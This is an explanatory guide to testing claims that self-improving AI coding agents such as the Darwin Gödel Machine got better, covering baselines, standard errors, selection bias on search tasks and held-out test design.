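# How to test a claim that an AI agent improved itself

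## What a claim of self-improvement asserts and how it is tested

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that changes parts of itself to do better on later tasks. The idea of self-improving programs is older than language models, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through several decades of computer science. One early example is the Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the rewrite will be beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for practical systems, so researchers today rely on tests. They let an agent change itself, run the changed agent on a set of problems, and compare its score with the score it had before. Most published claims are based on these two scores, and a careless comparison can exaggerate the difference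 between them.

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and they normally stay fixed afterward. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so software around it sends it instructions (the prompt), carries out the commands it writes, and returns the results. This layer of code, prompts and tools is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make an agent.

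Ren and colleagues divide the field into work that updates the weights and work that updates the scaffold. The claims discussed here concern the scaffold, and "self-modification" means a change that an agent makes to its own scaffold while its model's weights stay fixed. Any gain therefore comes from getting more out of the same model. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the change must persist and alter later behaviour. Retrying a task after a failure is not self-improvement in this sense, but an agent that writes a retry routine into its own code may have improved itself.

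### Benchmarks and pass@1

Measuring the effect requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a grader that marks each answer right or wrong. Coding tasks work well because ordinary software tests can grade the answers automatically.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports, checked by human reviewers, from 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research institute Epoch AI. The agent receives the project's code and the report but not the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, it solves the task only if every test passes on the changed code.

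Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust exercises from Exercism, a website that teaches programming. On Polyglot's public leaderboard, a model that fails an exercise sees the test results and gets a second attempt, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains.

Self-improving coding agents are usually measured by pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves at the first attempt. The Polyglot leaderboard reports pass@2, which also counts the second attempt, so its figures can't be compared directly with pass@1 figures. An attempt here means an answer submitted to the grader. A scaffold may draft three solutions and choose one to submit, and the result still counts as pass@1 as long as the agent hasn't seen any of the grader's tests.

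### The search loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-improving agents of this kind come from a search loop that picks an existing agent as parent, diagnoses its failures, edits its code, scores the result, keeps or discards it, and repeats. The best-known case is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its starting agent was a deliberately plain coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 Anthropic model. The agent had one tool for running shell commands and another that could only view, create or overwrite whole files. The search then ran for 80 iterations, each of which produced one modified agent, or variant.

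An iteration opens with the choice of a parent from the archive, a growing store of agents that at first holds only the starting agent. The draw is random but weighted. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n children that can still edit code, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and the chance of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scorers. The second favours agents that the search has not explored much. A childless agent at 50% has a weight of 0.50 and a childless agent at 20% a weight of about 0.05, a tenfold difference; once the stronger agent has four working children, its weight drops to 0.10.

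Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the failure instead of the parent. It receives the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed: the log of the parent's actions, the code change it submitted, and the hidden tests and their results. The o1 model then proposes one improvement, which it is instructed to keep general and not tailor to the failed task. In this role o1 is a helper model, a language model other than the one being tested that diagnoses failures, writes changes or picks answers.

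On SWE-bench Verified, some of the DGM's iterations begin the diagnosis from a goal that the designers wrote in advance, rather than from a failed task. The three goals are to deal with empty submissions, with random variation between attempts, and with tasks that exceed the model's context window. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) sets out the rule in a re-analysis of the DGM's public logs. A parent that qualifies for all three goals gets a diagnosis of an actual failed task only about 42% of the time, based on the probabilities He gives.

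The parent then receives the proposal, worded like an ordinary request to a software engineer, and carries it out in its own code. This step is the actual self-modification. The changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent are fairly mundane. One let the file tool display a chosen range of lines. Another let it replace a single passage without overwriting the rest of the file. A third made the agent check its submission and start over, for up to three attempts, if the submission was empty or touched only test files.

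Scoring each variant on all 500 tasks would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues score in stages. They first test every variant on 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, they test it on 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, they test it on another 140, for a total of 200. All of these are search tasks, because their results guide which variants the search makes, keeps or chooses.

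The loop keeps a variant if it runs and can still edit code, even if it does not beat its parent. In the SWE-bench search, 51.3% of the variants met that condition, and the loop discarded the rest. Zhang and colleagues keep mediocre variants on purpose because they may lead to better ones, and the best agent's ancestors include two variants that scored below their own parents. The agent edits its own code but cannot change the researchers' rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

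After the last iteration, the researchers report the best agent in the archive. A run is one complete search, from the starting agent to that final choice. In the main run, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, produced an agent that scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 14.2% for its starting agent.

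### How precise a score is

A score of 50.0% looks exact, but the same agent would have scored somewhat differently on another 200 tasks of the same kind. It might well do so on the same 200, since language models choose their words partly at random. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For an agent that solves a share p of n tasks it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side of the score, here roughly 43% to 57%, will contain the agent's true success rate about 95% of the time. The standard error falls slowly as tasks are added. For the same 50% score, it is about 6.5 points on 60 tasks and about 16 on 10, so the DGM's 10-task first stage can show that a variant is broken but gives very little information about how good it is.

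Noise of this size cannot explain a rise from 20% to 50%. Even if the lower score came from 60 tasks and the higher from 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and the rise is nearly five times that. This calculation assumes that the agent was chosen before it was tested, but a search tests many agents and picks one based on their scores.

### Three claims that need different evidence

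Even if the 30 points are real, it is unclear what they are evidence for. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and separates claims about the finished system from claims about the process that produced it. In practice, people treat at least three different claims as one.

The most modest claim is that the final agent is better than the starting agent. To test it, researchers run both agents on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search, with the same language model, grader, and limits on time and money per task. The test is the same whether an AI agent or a human engineer wrote the winning scaffold. Chen and colleagues found that 60% of the 90 studies included an evaluation on tasks not used for selection, but an AI assistant did much of the classifying. In the random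 sample that human readers checked, the share was 45%.

Anyone who claims that an agent got better also needs to state what it got better at. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain say SWE-bench Verified is limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. A higher score on it supports a claim about that kind of work, but a claim about programming in general would need results from other tasks.

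A second claim is that the search method is better than other methods. Testing this claim requires comparing whole searches. Each method has to start from the same agent and language model, use comparable resources, and have its final agent tested on the same held-out tasks. Scores from separate papers cannot show which search works better. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists the DGM's rise from 20.0% to 50.0% beside a rise from 17.0% to 53.0% for SICA, another agent that edits its own code, but warns that evaluation settings differ across papers. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to the required comparison because it runs the DGM and two other methods with the same scaffold and model, and counts each complete run, rather than each task, as one observation.

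The baseline can be as simple as the starting agent trying each problem many times for the same money, and need not be another self-improving agent. Chen and colleagues found a comparison at a matched budget in only 37% of the 90 studies they examined.

The third claim, and the one the phrase "self-improvement" most naturally suggests, is that the agent's own self-modifications caused the gain. It is also the hardest to establish, because other parts of the loop can contribute to the gain. In the DGM, o1 supplies the diagnoses, people wrote some of the goals and all of the rules, and the archive allows the search to build on whatever happened to work. A rising score among the variants a search keeps also fits several explanations. The edits may repair the failures that prompted them, they may help regardless of those failures, or selection may simply be retaining lucky variants. *A Relative-Computability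 Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that a stronger final agent is not enough to identify which part of the process changed.

Zhang and colleagues expect the agent's own progress to matter because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding should become better at modifying itself. They call this a key assumption, and an experiment can test it. The experiment is a fixed-improver control, which repeats the search but has the unmodified starting agent write every change. The helper model, archive rules, tasks and number of variants stay the same. In the DGM's pseudocode, only one line changes, so that the starting agent modifies each parent instead of the parent modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues ran such a control. If the two searches end at about the same level, the method may still be useful,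 but there is no evidence that the agent's growing skill contributed.

None of the three claims guarantees the next. A search can produce a much better agent and still do worse than plain repeated sampling at the same price. It can also do worse than repeated sampling even when the agent's self-modifications help, because the benefit may not justify the cost.

Some authors also claim that later versions of the agent are better improvers than earlier ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues ask for a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later version the same system to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. A fixed-improver control cannot replace the swap test, because over a whole run the two searches diverge and end up working on different agents. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' census that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison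 and 4 reported a swap test at a matched budget.

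## Choosing the starting agent and the agents to beat

The DGM's 30-point gain depends as much on its starting score of 20.0% as on its final score of 50.0%. Readers can check whether 20.0% was a fair starting point by looking up what other agents scored with the same language model.

### What the same model scored in other agents

Anthropic built an agent around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) describes the agent's prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent solved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with a previous best of 45%.

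That description also fits the DGM's starting agent, which had a shell tool and an edit tool too, but the edit tools worked differently. Anthropic's engineers tried several ways for the model to specify a change and found string replacement the most reliable. The model gives the old passage and the new one, and the tool swaps them only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again. The DGM's edit tool could only overwrite files, so to change one line the agent had to reproduce the whole file without a mistake. When the search later added string replacement, part of the gain came from catching up with a design that Anthropic had already published.

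In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues looked for a public agent to compare with the DGM and chose OpenHands, then the best open-source entry whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. With the same model, OpenHands solved 53.0% of the full benchmark and 51.0% of the 200 tasks on which they scored their own best agent. After 80 iterations, the DGM performed about as well as OpenHands, and Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable.

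They were right to recompute the OpenHands score on their own 200 tasks, because those tasks don't represent the full benchmark. Of the 200, 153 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the other 47 come from only two of the remaining 11 projects. OpenHands does about equally well on these tasks and on the full benchmark, so Anthropic's 49% on the full benchmark is probably a fair comparison too. But the OpenHands and Anthropic scores are not quite independent. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), OpenHands kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message, which gives general instructions before the task.

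The starting agent's weakness is even clearer with a newer model. Zhang and colleagues tested their starting agent and their best agent with two other models, scoring each combination on 200 tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also reported 63.7% without a custom scaffold, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a tally of Anthropic's announcements.

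| Language model | DGM's starting agent | DGM's best agent | Agents built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 49% (Anthropic, all tasks); 51.0% (OpenHands, same 200 tasks) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 63.7% (Anthropic's figure, from Keenable) |

Claude 3.7 scored about 15 points higher than Claude 3.5 when Anthropic tested them, but no higher in the DGM's starting agent. All three models scored between 19% and 23% in that agent, and between 33.0% and 59.5% in the best agent. The starting scaffold was limiting the models, and much of the search's improvement came from removing that limit.

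It's less clear what the obstacle was. The starting agent could have used shell commands instead of its clumsy overwrite tool, and the description of its shell tool even explained how to print lines 10 to 25 of a file. Mini-SWE-agent, a public agent of about 100 lines of code, has only a shell and does very well with later models. The overwrite tool may have done harm just by being available, if the model used it for edits it would otherwise have made through the shell. A cheap test would be to replace that tool by hand with one that does string replacement, and score the agent before any search begins. Zhang and colleagues estimate $350 for 60 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), so 200 tasks would cost about $1,200.

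### What a light start can show

Zhang and colleagues made the starting agent "intentionally lightweight" so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This makes statistical sense because larger gains take fewer tasks to detect. A rise from 20% to 50% exceeds two standard errors with about 20 tasks per agent. A rise from 70.6% to 75.4%, which is more typical of a strong starting agent, needs nearly 700 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Both figures treat the two scores as independent, and testing both agents on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. Because scoring each variant costs money, a search that starts with a high-scoring agent may not test enough tasks to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

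This defence works for the claim that an agent can find useful changes to its own code, and for comparing two searches that begin from the same agent, such as the DGM and its fixed-improver control, since both have the same room to improve. It does not work for the claim that the final agent is better than what engineers already have. Gains from a weak start also give little idea of how much a good agent would gain from the same search. Even the ranking of two search methods may change with a better starting agent. From a weak start, the winner may be whichever method finds string replacement first, and that advantage disappears if every agent has it from the beginning.

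### The comparison with Aider on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues compare the DGM on Polyglot with Aider, an open-source coding agent whose developer also runs the Polyglot leaderboard. They report that their starting agent scored below Aider and their best agent scored far above it.

Zhang and colleagues leave out the leaderboard's second attempt because they think this is closer to real programming, where the agent has no hidden tests to consult. That is reasonable, but it affects the two agents unequally. Aider's developers judge their program by a score that includes the second attempt, while the DGM's search kept and chose its variants by the same first-attempt score used in the comparison. Running both agents with the same model, once with the second attempt and once without it, would solve this problem.

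The choice of model also matters. The rise from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot was measured with o3-mini solving the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the starting agent scored 32.0% and the best agent 33.3%; with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they scored 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but each difference is only about three exercises out of 225, well under one standard error. Switching the unmodified starting agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) raised its score more than the whole search did with o3-mini.

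### When the baseline is out of date

Models improve so quickly that a gain can disappear between an experiment's design and its publication. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Their method modifies agents in groups that share records of past attempts. To save money, they ran the first 20 iterations with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the last 10 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 51-point gain therefore combines the effects of a better scaffold and a better model.

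Mini-SWE-agent, a hundred-line program that anyone can download, scores 70.6% on the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The search, which cost an estimated $13,000, ended 0.4 points higher. Weng and colleagues also ran a version of the DGM on the same schedule of models, and it ended at 56.7%, about 14 points below mini-SWE-agent.

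These problems don't undermine Weng and colleagues' comparison between the two searches, which used the same models and produced the same number of agents. They also ran their first and best agents on the same models, and report that the best agent scored higher each time. That is the right test of whether the scaffold improved, and its results would have made a better headline than the rise from 20.0% to 71.0%. Their comparison with agents built by people has a similar problem because the models differed. Their agent ran on Claude, while OpenHands and Aider ran on GPT-5.

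This also happens outside coding. In a re-evaluation of web-browsing agents, a newer agent without a memory matched older agents that had one.

### How much gain remains from a strong start

Live-SWE-agent, which Xia and colleagues built on top of mini-SWE-agent, gives some idea of how much custom tools can add to a capable agent. The prompt encourages the agent to write its own tools while it works on a task, such as a search script that skips irrelevant folders or a program that displays an unusual file format. After each step, the agent is reminded to consider whether a new tool would help. It discards these tools when the task ends, so this is not lasting self-improvement.

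| Language model | Mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |

None of these four gains is convincing by itself, since even the largest is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent. It is more persuasive that all four are in the same direction. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while SWE-agent, a hand-built agent of nearly 7,000 lines of code, scored 43.6%. That difference is less than one standard error.

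Xia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on 50 tasks, in which the score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose 14 points, from 62.0% to 76.0%, nearly three times the gain on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the result from all 500 tasks is the better one to use. In the same small experiment, the score with GPT-5 nano, a small model, fell from 44.0% to 14.0%. The model misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

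The share of failures removed is useful for comparing gains from different starting points. The DGM began with 80% of its tasks unsolved and removed 38% of those failures. Live-SWE-agent removed between 8% and 16% of mini-SWE-agent's failures. The DGM's gain is still larger by this measure, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison of 30 percentage points with 3 or 4 would suggest. If some of the remaining tasks are impossible because their tests are faulty, the true shares are higher, especially for the stronger starting agent.

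A small gain may also reflect a limit of the benchmark. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, removed all the advanced tools and left only basic ones for shell commands, reading, writing and editing. Its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* shows that the score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed very little. Verdent concludes that the benchmark is not very sensitive to tool design. If so, a search could invent excellent tools and still barely raise the score on these tasks.

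Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with three systems that modify themselves in a search run beforehand. On a set of 60 tasks, Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0%, against 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the DGM and 50.0% for SICA. Its lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is five tasks, less than one standard error. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include plain mini-SWE-agent on those 60 tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the lead came from making tools and how much from starting with a better agent.

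### Published scores, public agents and the original code

Researchers can measure a modified agent against a published score, a public agent they run themselves, or the original code rerun under the same conditions.

Comparing the starting agent with a published score quickly shows whether it is weak, without the need to run the other agent. Published scores are less reliable for judging a small gain, because the two agents may also differ in model version, spending limits or test set-up. When Anthropic's engineers inspected failed tasks, they found some in which the model had behaved correctly and a fault in the set-up had caused the failure. Xia and colleagues took all their baseline scores from earlier publications. They kept mini-SWE-agent's limits of 250 steps and $3 per task, which removes one difference, but faults in the set-up could still account for a point or two, which is a large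 part of a 3-point gain but hardly matters for a gain of 30.

Running a public agent on the same tasks, with the same model and limits, removes most of these differences. It also shows prospective users whether the self-modified agent is better than one they could download today. But researchers have less reason to tune the public agent than their own, and a badly configured agent is easy to beat. A win also does not show that self-modification was responsible, since the two agents probably differ in dozens of ways.

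A test of self-improvement has to compare the modified agent with its own original code. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule strictly. The benchmark asks agents to improve the code that trains AI models rather than their own scaffolds, but the rule applies to self-improvement too. An agent gets four hours on one graphics processor to rewrite a research project's training algorithm. The researchers then run the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator that the agent could not use. They run the project's original code with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator, so that only the source code differs. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the new code scored worse than the original.

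Chi and colleagues call this the strictest comparison available. It is strict about resources, but it doesn't make a weak baseline stronger. The DGM's starting agent would still score about 20% however carefully anyone reran it. Chi and colleagues address that problem separately by excluding toys and tutorials and admitting only projects whose authors actually use the training algorithm in question. A test of a self-improving agent needs both a starting agent that somebody would choose to use and equal conditions for the original and modified versions.

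### A procedure for choosing and tuning the baseline

1. Decide which claim the comparison has to support. To show that self-modification improved an agent, compare it with its own original code. To show that the result is useful, compare it with a good public agent as well.

2. Fix the exact version of the language model and use it in every agent. If the model has to change during the search, score the starting agent again with the final model and report the gain from that score.

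3. Before the search, look up what the model's developer and a simple public agent scored with the same model. Epoch AI is a useful source, since by default it runs models in a plain loop with a shell tool and a text editor. Then score the starting agent on 100 of the search tasks. If the published score comes from 500 tasks of the same kind, a shortfall of more than about 11 points is unlikely to be noise.

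4. If the starting agent falls short, read the records of its failures and repair the basic faults by hand. Typical ones are edits that fail without warning, wrong file paths, empty submissions and time limits that cut the agent off. Anthropic's engineers cured one common path error simply by making the tool insist on full paths. Freeze the repaired agent before the search begins and call it the strong start.

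5. Give the public agent the same care. Set an allowance in advance, either in hours or in scored trials, equal to what went into the strong start. Tune on the search tasks only, and publish every change along with the number of settings tried.

6. Run the starting agent, the final agent and the public agent on the same held-out tasks during the same period, with the same grader and the same limits on steps, time and money. Save the result of every task so that the agents can be compared task by task. If a rerun costs too much, recompute the public agent's score on those tasks from its published results, as Zhang and colleagues did for OpenHands, and say so.

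7. If there is money for two searches, run one from the light start and one from the strong start. If there is money for only one, use the strong start for a claim about usefulness. A light start is acceptable for comparing search methods, provided that the final score appears beside the public agent's and not only as a gain.

8. Shortly before publication, put a current model into both the starting agent and the final agent and score them again. The result can go either way. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the DGM's gain on SWE-bench Verified grew from 30 points to 40.5, and its gain on Polyglot shrank from 16.5 points to 1.2.

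## Keeping the final test apart from the search

A fair starting agent makes the lower of the two scores reliable. The higher score can still mislead, because the researchers picked that agent out of dozens for scoring well. A high score comes partly from ability and partly from luck, and picking the highest favours both. On average, then, the winning score exceeds the agent's true ability, even if nobody has made a mistake. This excess is called selection bias.

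### How picking the winner inflates its score

Suppose a search produces 80 variants, all with the same true success rate as the starting agent, 30%. The researchers score each variant on 60 tasks, and chance affects each result independently. A variant solves 18 tasks on average, and its score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/60) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. About one variant in 28, or about three of the 80, will solve 25 tasks or more. Those three would pass the DGM's 40% threshold for further testing even though they are no better than the rest.

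If the noise follows the usual bell curve, the expected score of the best of k equally good variants is

true ability + m(k) × SE,

where m(k) is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.43 for 80 and 2.75 for 200. With 80 variants the excess is 2.43 × 5.9 ≈ 14 points. The researchers would announce a rise from 30% to about 44%, all of it luck. A smaller search hardly helps, since even 40 variants give a bias of nearly 13 points. More tasks help more, because four times as many tasks halve the standard error and the bias with it.

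Fourteen points is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every task is equally uncertain and that luck is independent across variants. But all the variants face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up, including the starting agent's, so this kind of luck doesn't affect which variant wins. The results on many tasks also don't depend on luck. Suppose every variant solves 12 of the 60 tasks, none solves another 36, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 12. The average is still 30%, but only 12 results can vary, so the standard error falls to 2.9 points and the winner's expected excess to about 7. Researchers can estimate their own figure by running the starting agent several times on the search tasks and counting how many results change.

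Rerunning the winner on the same tasks would expose this kind of luck, since lucky results tend not to repeat, but it could miss a change that helps on those tasks and few others. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a likely example. At its ninth iteration, the agent, SICA, wrote a tool that finds where a name is defined by parsing the structure of Python code. Scores went up, and Robeyns and colleagues suggest that this may be because their benchmarks were mostly in Python. Because the tool works, rerunning the same tasks would confirm the gain, but a Python parser is no use in a project written in Go.

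### Adding new tasks to the old ones

On SWE-bench Verified, the DGM tested its leading variants first on 60 tasks and then on 140 more. Luck on the first 60 doesn't raise scores on the new tasks, but it still inflates the overall score, which counts all 200. In the example above, the winner scores about 44% on the old tasks and 30% on the new ones, or 34.3% overall. The bias shrinks from 14 points to about 4 because the old tasks are only 60 of the 200.

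The larger test also gives researchers another chance to select a lucky score. If five equally good variants reach the 200-task stage and the researchers report the highest score, luck on the 140 new tasks adds about 3 points. Luck worth 7 or 8 points cannot explain most of the DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but it could explain most or all of a gain of 5 or 10 points from a search with the same stages.

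Reporting the 140 new tasks separately would remove the bias from the first stage at no cost. Testing on tasks that no stage had used would remove the remaining bias, and SWE-bench Verified had 300 of them. Scoring the starting and final agents on all 300 would have cost about $3,500, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

### The DGM's scores inside and outside its search tasks

Zhang and colleagues did run both the starting agent and the best agent from the search on the full Polyglot benchmark. During the search, variants first attempted 10 exercises, and those that solved more than 40% went on to a set of 50. The starting agent scored 14.0% on that set and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the 50 exercises were no easier than the rest. The best agent scored 38.0% on the set but 30.7% on the full benchmark, about 7 points lower.

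The full benchmark includes the 50 search exercises, so its score also partly reflects performance on them. Subtracting their results gives an estimate for the other 175 exercises, which is calculated from the published percentages and not reported by Zhang and colleagues. Of the 225 exercises in the full benchmark, 14.2% is 32 and 30.7% is 69. Of the 50 search exercises, 14.0% is 7 and 38.0% is 19.

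| Exercises | Starting agent solved | Best agent solved | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used in the search | 7 (14.0%) | 19 (38.0%) | 24.0 |
| 175 others | 25 (14.3%) | 50 (28.6%) | 14.3 |
| All 225 | 32 (14.2%) | 69 (30.7%) | 16.4 |

The subtraction assumes that both agents repeated their results on the 50 exercises when they took the full test. If some of the best agent's 19 successes were lucky and didn't repeat, it must have solved more than 50 of the other 175 exercises, and its gain on those could be about 16 points. The 175 also include nine of the ten first-stage exercises, so they aren't entirely separate from the search. Even so, a gain of 14 points on 175 exercises is more than three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

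How much the gain shrank outside the search tasks is less certain. It fell from 24 points to 14, but one side of the comparison had only 50 exercises, so the standard error of that 10-point drop is between 9 and 10 points. This one run shows the drop that selection bias predicts, but it gives only a rough idea of how large such drops usually are.

### Testing each agent on the other benchmark

To test whether their agents had merely fitted the search tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent from each search on the benchmark used in the other. The agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot search solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0%. Neither search had used the benchmark on which its agent was then tested, so selection bias cannot have raised these scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that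 the agents acquired general skill.

The result on Polyglot supports them. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 65 exercises, compared with 32 for the starting agent, a difference of nearly four standard errors. It solved only four fewer than the agent evolved on Polyglot, and its gain of 14.7 points is almost the same as the 14.3 points in the table for exercises outside the search. The improvement probably carried over because it came from repairing the starting agent's poor tools, which helps with almost any coding task.

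The evidence in the other direction is weak. A score of 24.5% is consistent with solving 49 of 200 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used 200 tasks when they tried other models on SWE-bench. The starting agent's 20.0% would then be 40 tasks. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 13.

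Each agent seems to have changed models as well as benchmarks, because the starting scores of 14.2% and 20.0% are those of o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The Polyglot agent gained only about one point even on Polyglot when it ran on Claude, so its small gain on SWE-bench may have more to do with the model than with the new tasks. Scoring the starting agent and both evolved agents on each benchmark with each model would separate the two explanations.

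### How other searches divide their tasks

Robeyns and colleagues measured SICA's rise from 17% to 53% entirely on tasks that also guided its search, a fixed random set of 50 from SWE-bench Verified. At each iteration, the best agent so far, judged on score, cost and speed together, writes the next version. The SWE-bench score reached 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13 and jumped to 53% at iteration 14. The last iteration scored 51%, and the last seven averaged about 45%. SICA clearly improved on these 50 tasks, but 53% is the highest of 16 scores and is probably a few points too high. The scores don't show how much SICA improved on other tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

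The system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) chooses which agent to modify based on how well that agent's descendants have done. Its largest search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Since that left no tasks for a final test, the researchers used SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of 300 tasks, and removed the 93 that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the remaining 207, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

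That is the right way to do it, but the gain is 11 tasks, little more than one standard error. Wang and colleagues also give scores for all 300 tasks, so the result on the 93 shared ones can be found by subtraction. The agent went from solving 60 of those to solving 64, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 5.3 points on unseen tasks. If the search had badly overfitted, the gain should be larger on the shared tasks. With so few tasks, a modest amount of overfitting could still go undetected.

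Weng and colleagues use 50 tasks for most of their SWE-bench search and test only the two leading agents on all 500. The 50 search tasks make up a tenth of the final score, so a bias of 14 points on them would add only 1.4 points to the total. On Polyglot they search with only 10 exercises, which leaves almost the whole benchmark unused for the final test but gives the search very little information about which agents are good.

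Other researchers have since used the DGM's first 60 SWE-bench tasks as a small benchmark. Wang and colleagues used them in a cheaper comparison, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that scored 78.3% on them. All 60 tasks come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx. Repeated use creates a slower kind of selection. If researchers keep developing the methods that do well on these tasks and drop the others, the surviving methods will suit the tasks, even if each new search starts from scratch.

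EverMind's *EvoAgentBench*, a test suite for methods that let agents learn from earlier tasks, keeps the learning tasks separate from the test tasks. In software engineering, agents learn from 101 tasks and are tested on 26 others. The software blocks access to the test answers, so the separation doesn't depend on researchers following a rule. But the test is small. With 26 tasks, the standard error of a difference is around 13 points. One method that rewrites the agent's prompt lowered scores by 23 points with a smaller model and raised them by 25 with a larger one in the same agent. Results that vary this much are hard to interpret, even when the test tasks are kept separate.

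### Four ways to hold tasks out

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets and some had none. They argue that the kind of held-out set needed depends on how general the claimed skill is. An agent meant for one company's code can be tested on more of that company's code, while an agent meant for any programmer needs to be tested on a much wider range of code.

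The easiest method is to shuffle the benchmark before the search and set part of it aside. A random split removes selection bias, because luck on the search tasks gives no advantage on the rest. It doesn't detect habits that suit the whole benchmark, since both parts share the same projects and test tools. It also fails if closely related tasks end up in both parts. The DGM's 50 Polyglot exercises include one called "wordy" in Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, so a fifth version in the test set would test little that is new. The split should keep all versions of an exercise together.

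Holding out whole repositories (individual projects' code collections) gives a harder test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that an agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified may overfit to Python idioms, test frameworks or the layout of particular repositories. A split by repository detects overfitting to layout, and may detect overfitting to test frameworks if the held-out projects use different ones. The DGM's larger test set can't replace such a split, because Django dominates the 140 additional tasks as it did the first 60. The only new project is Astropy, an astronomy library, and a score of about 50% on its 22 tasks has a standard error of almost 11 percentage points.

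EverMind deliberately did the opposite with EvoAgentBench. Each test task has training tasks from the same group, so a method's failure can't be explained by a lack of related training tasks. This makes sense for measuring whether an agent learns from similar work, but a good result doesn't show that the agent could help with an unfamiliar project.

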